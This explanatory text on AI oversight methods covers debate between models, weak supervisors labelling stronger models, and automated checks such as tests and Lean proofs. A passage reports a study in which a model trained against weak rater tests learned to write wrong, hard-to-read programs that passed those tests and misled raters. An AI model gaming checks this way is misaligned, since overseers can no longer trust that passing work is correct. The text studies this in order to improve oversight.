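In debate, two models argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A rater who would never find the invalid step in a proof alone may be able to confirm the error once a debater points it out. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong beliefs. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI lowered it by 1.3%.

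*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger gain for people, from 41.3% to 57.6%. A gain on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been due to chance. Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that fall.

Debate did not help raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study. Those who saw two opposing cases, without rebuttals, were no more accurate than unassisted raters and did significantly worse than those who saw only evidence. Letting debaters answer one another might help, but someone would still have to judge which argument is better.

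*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way for a weaker model to label a stronger model's answers for training. It cites earlier experiments with four oversight games, in which debate worked best at a given difference in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger. When two responses are equally good, debaters with an incentive to win will still find reasons to prefer one, and raters may mistake a better argument for a better response.

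### Checks that need no preference

Programs can find some faults without preference judgments, by comparing a final answer with the correct one, running a database query or testing code on many inputs. On the mathematics problems, Ye and colleagues replaced the weak supervisor's comparisons with ones based on the correct answers. DPO then improved the model, even though the original examples still contained mistakes. With the same comparisons, label refinement produced examples about as accurate as the answers of a model trained on correct solutions.

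Passing a weak test can be easier than doing the actual task. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed a rater's first test, but after training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so raters depended more on their tests.

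The training set-up may have contributed here too, since it cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited program length, which could have encouraged dense code. But when the original team rewarded true correctness instead of the weaker substitutes, the trained models became more accurate and misled people much less often. Developers can measure how strong a test suite is by planting errors in correct programs and counting how many the tests catch.

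Computer-checked proofs avoid the problem of untested inputs. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and proof written in a formal language and verifies that every step follows from the rules, so a proof with a subtle gap fails even if it reads well. The main remaining risk is that the theorem states something other than what the user wanted, since the checker will accept any valid proof. Someone still has to confirm, for example, that the formal statement of "this program is secure" covers the attacks that matter.

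If raters split evenly between two programs and one fails a sound test, their preferences failed to reveal a fault. If both programs pass a thorough set of tests, the split is more likely to reflect differences in readability or taste, which developers can ask about directly. Only parts of a legal memo or a story can be checked this way. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that the memo gives the client the right advice.
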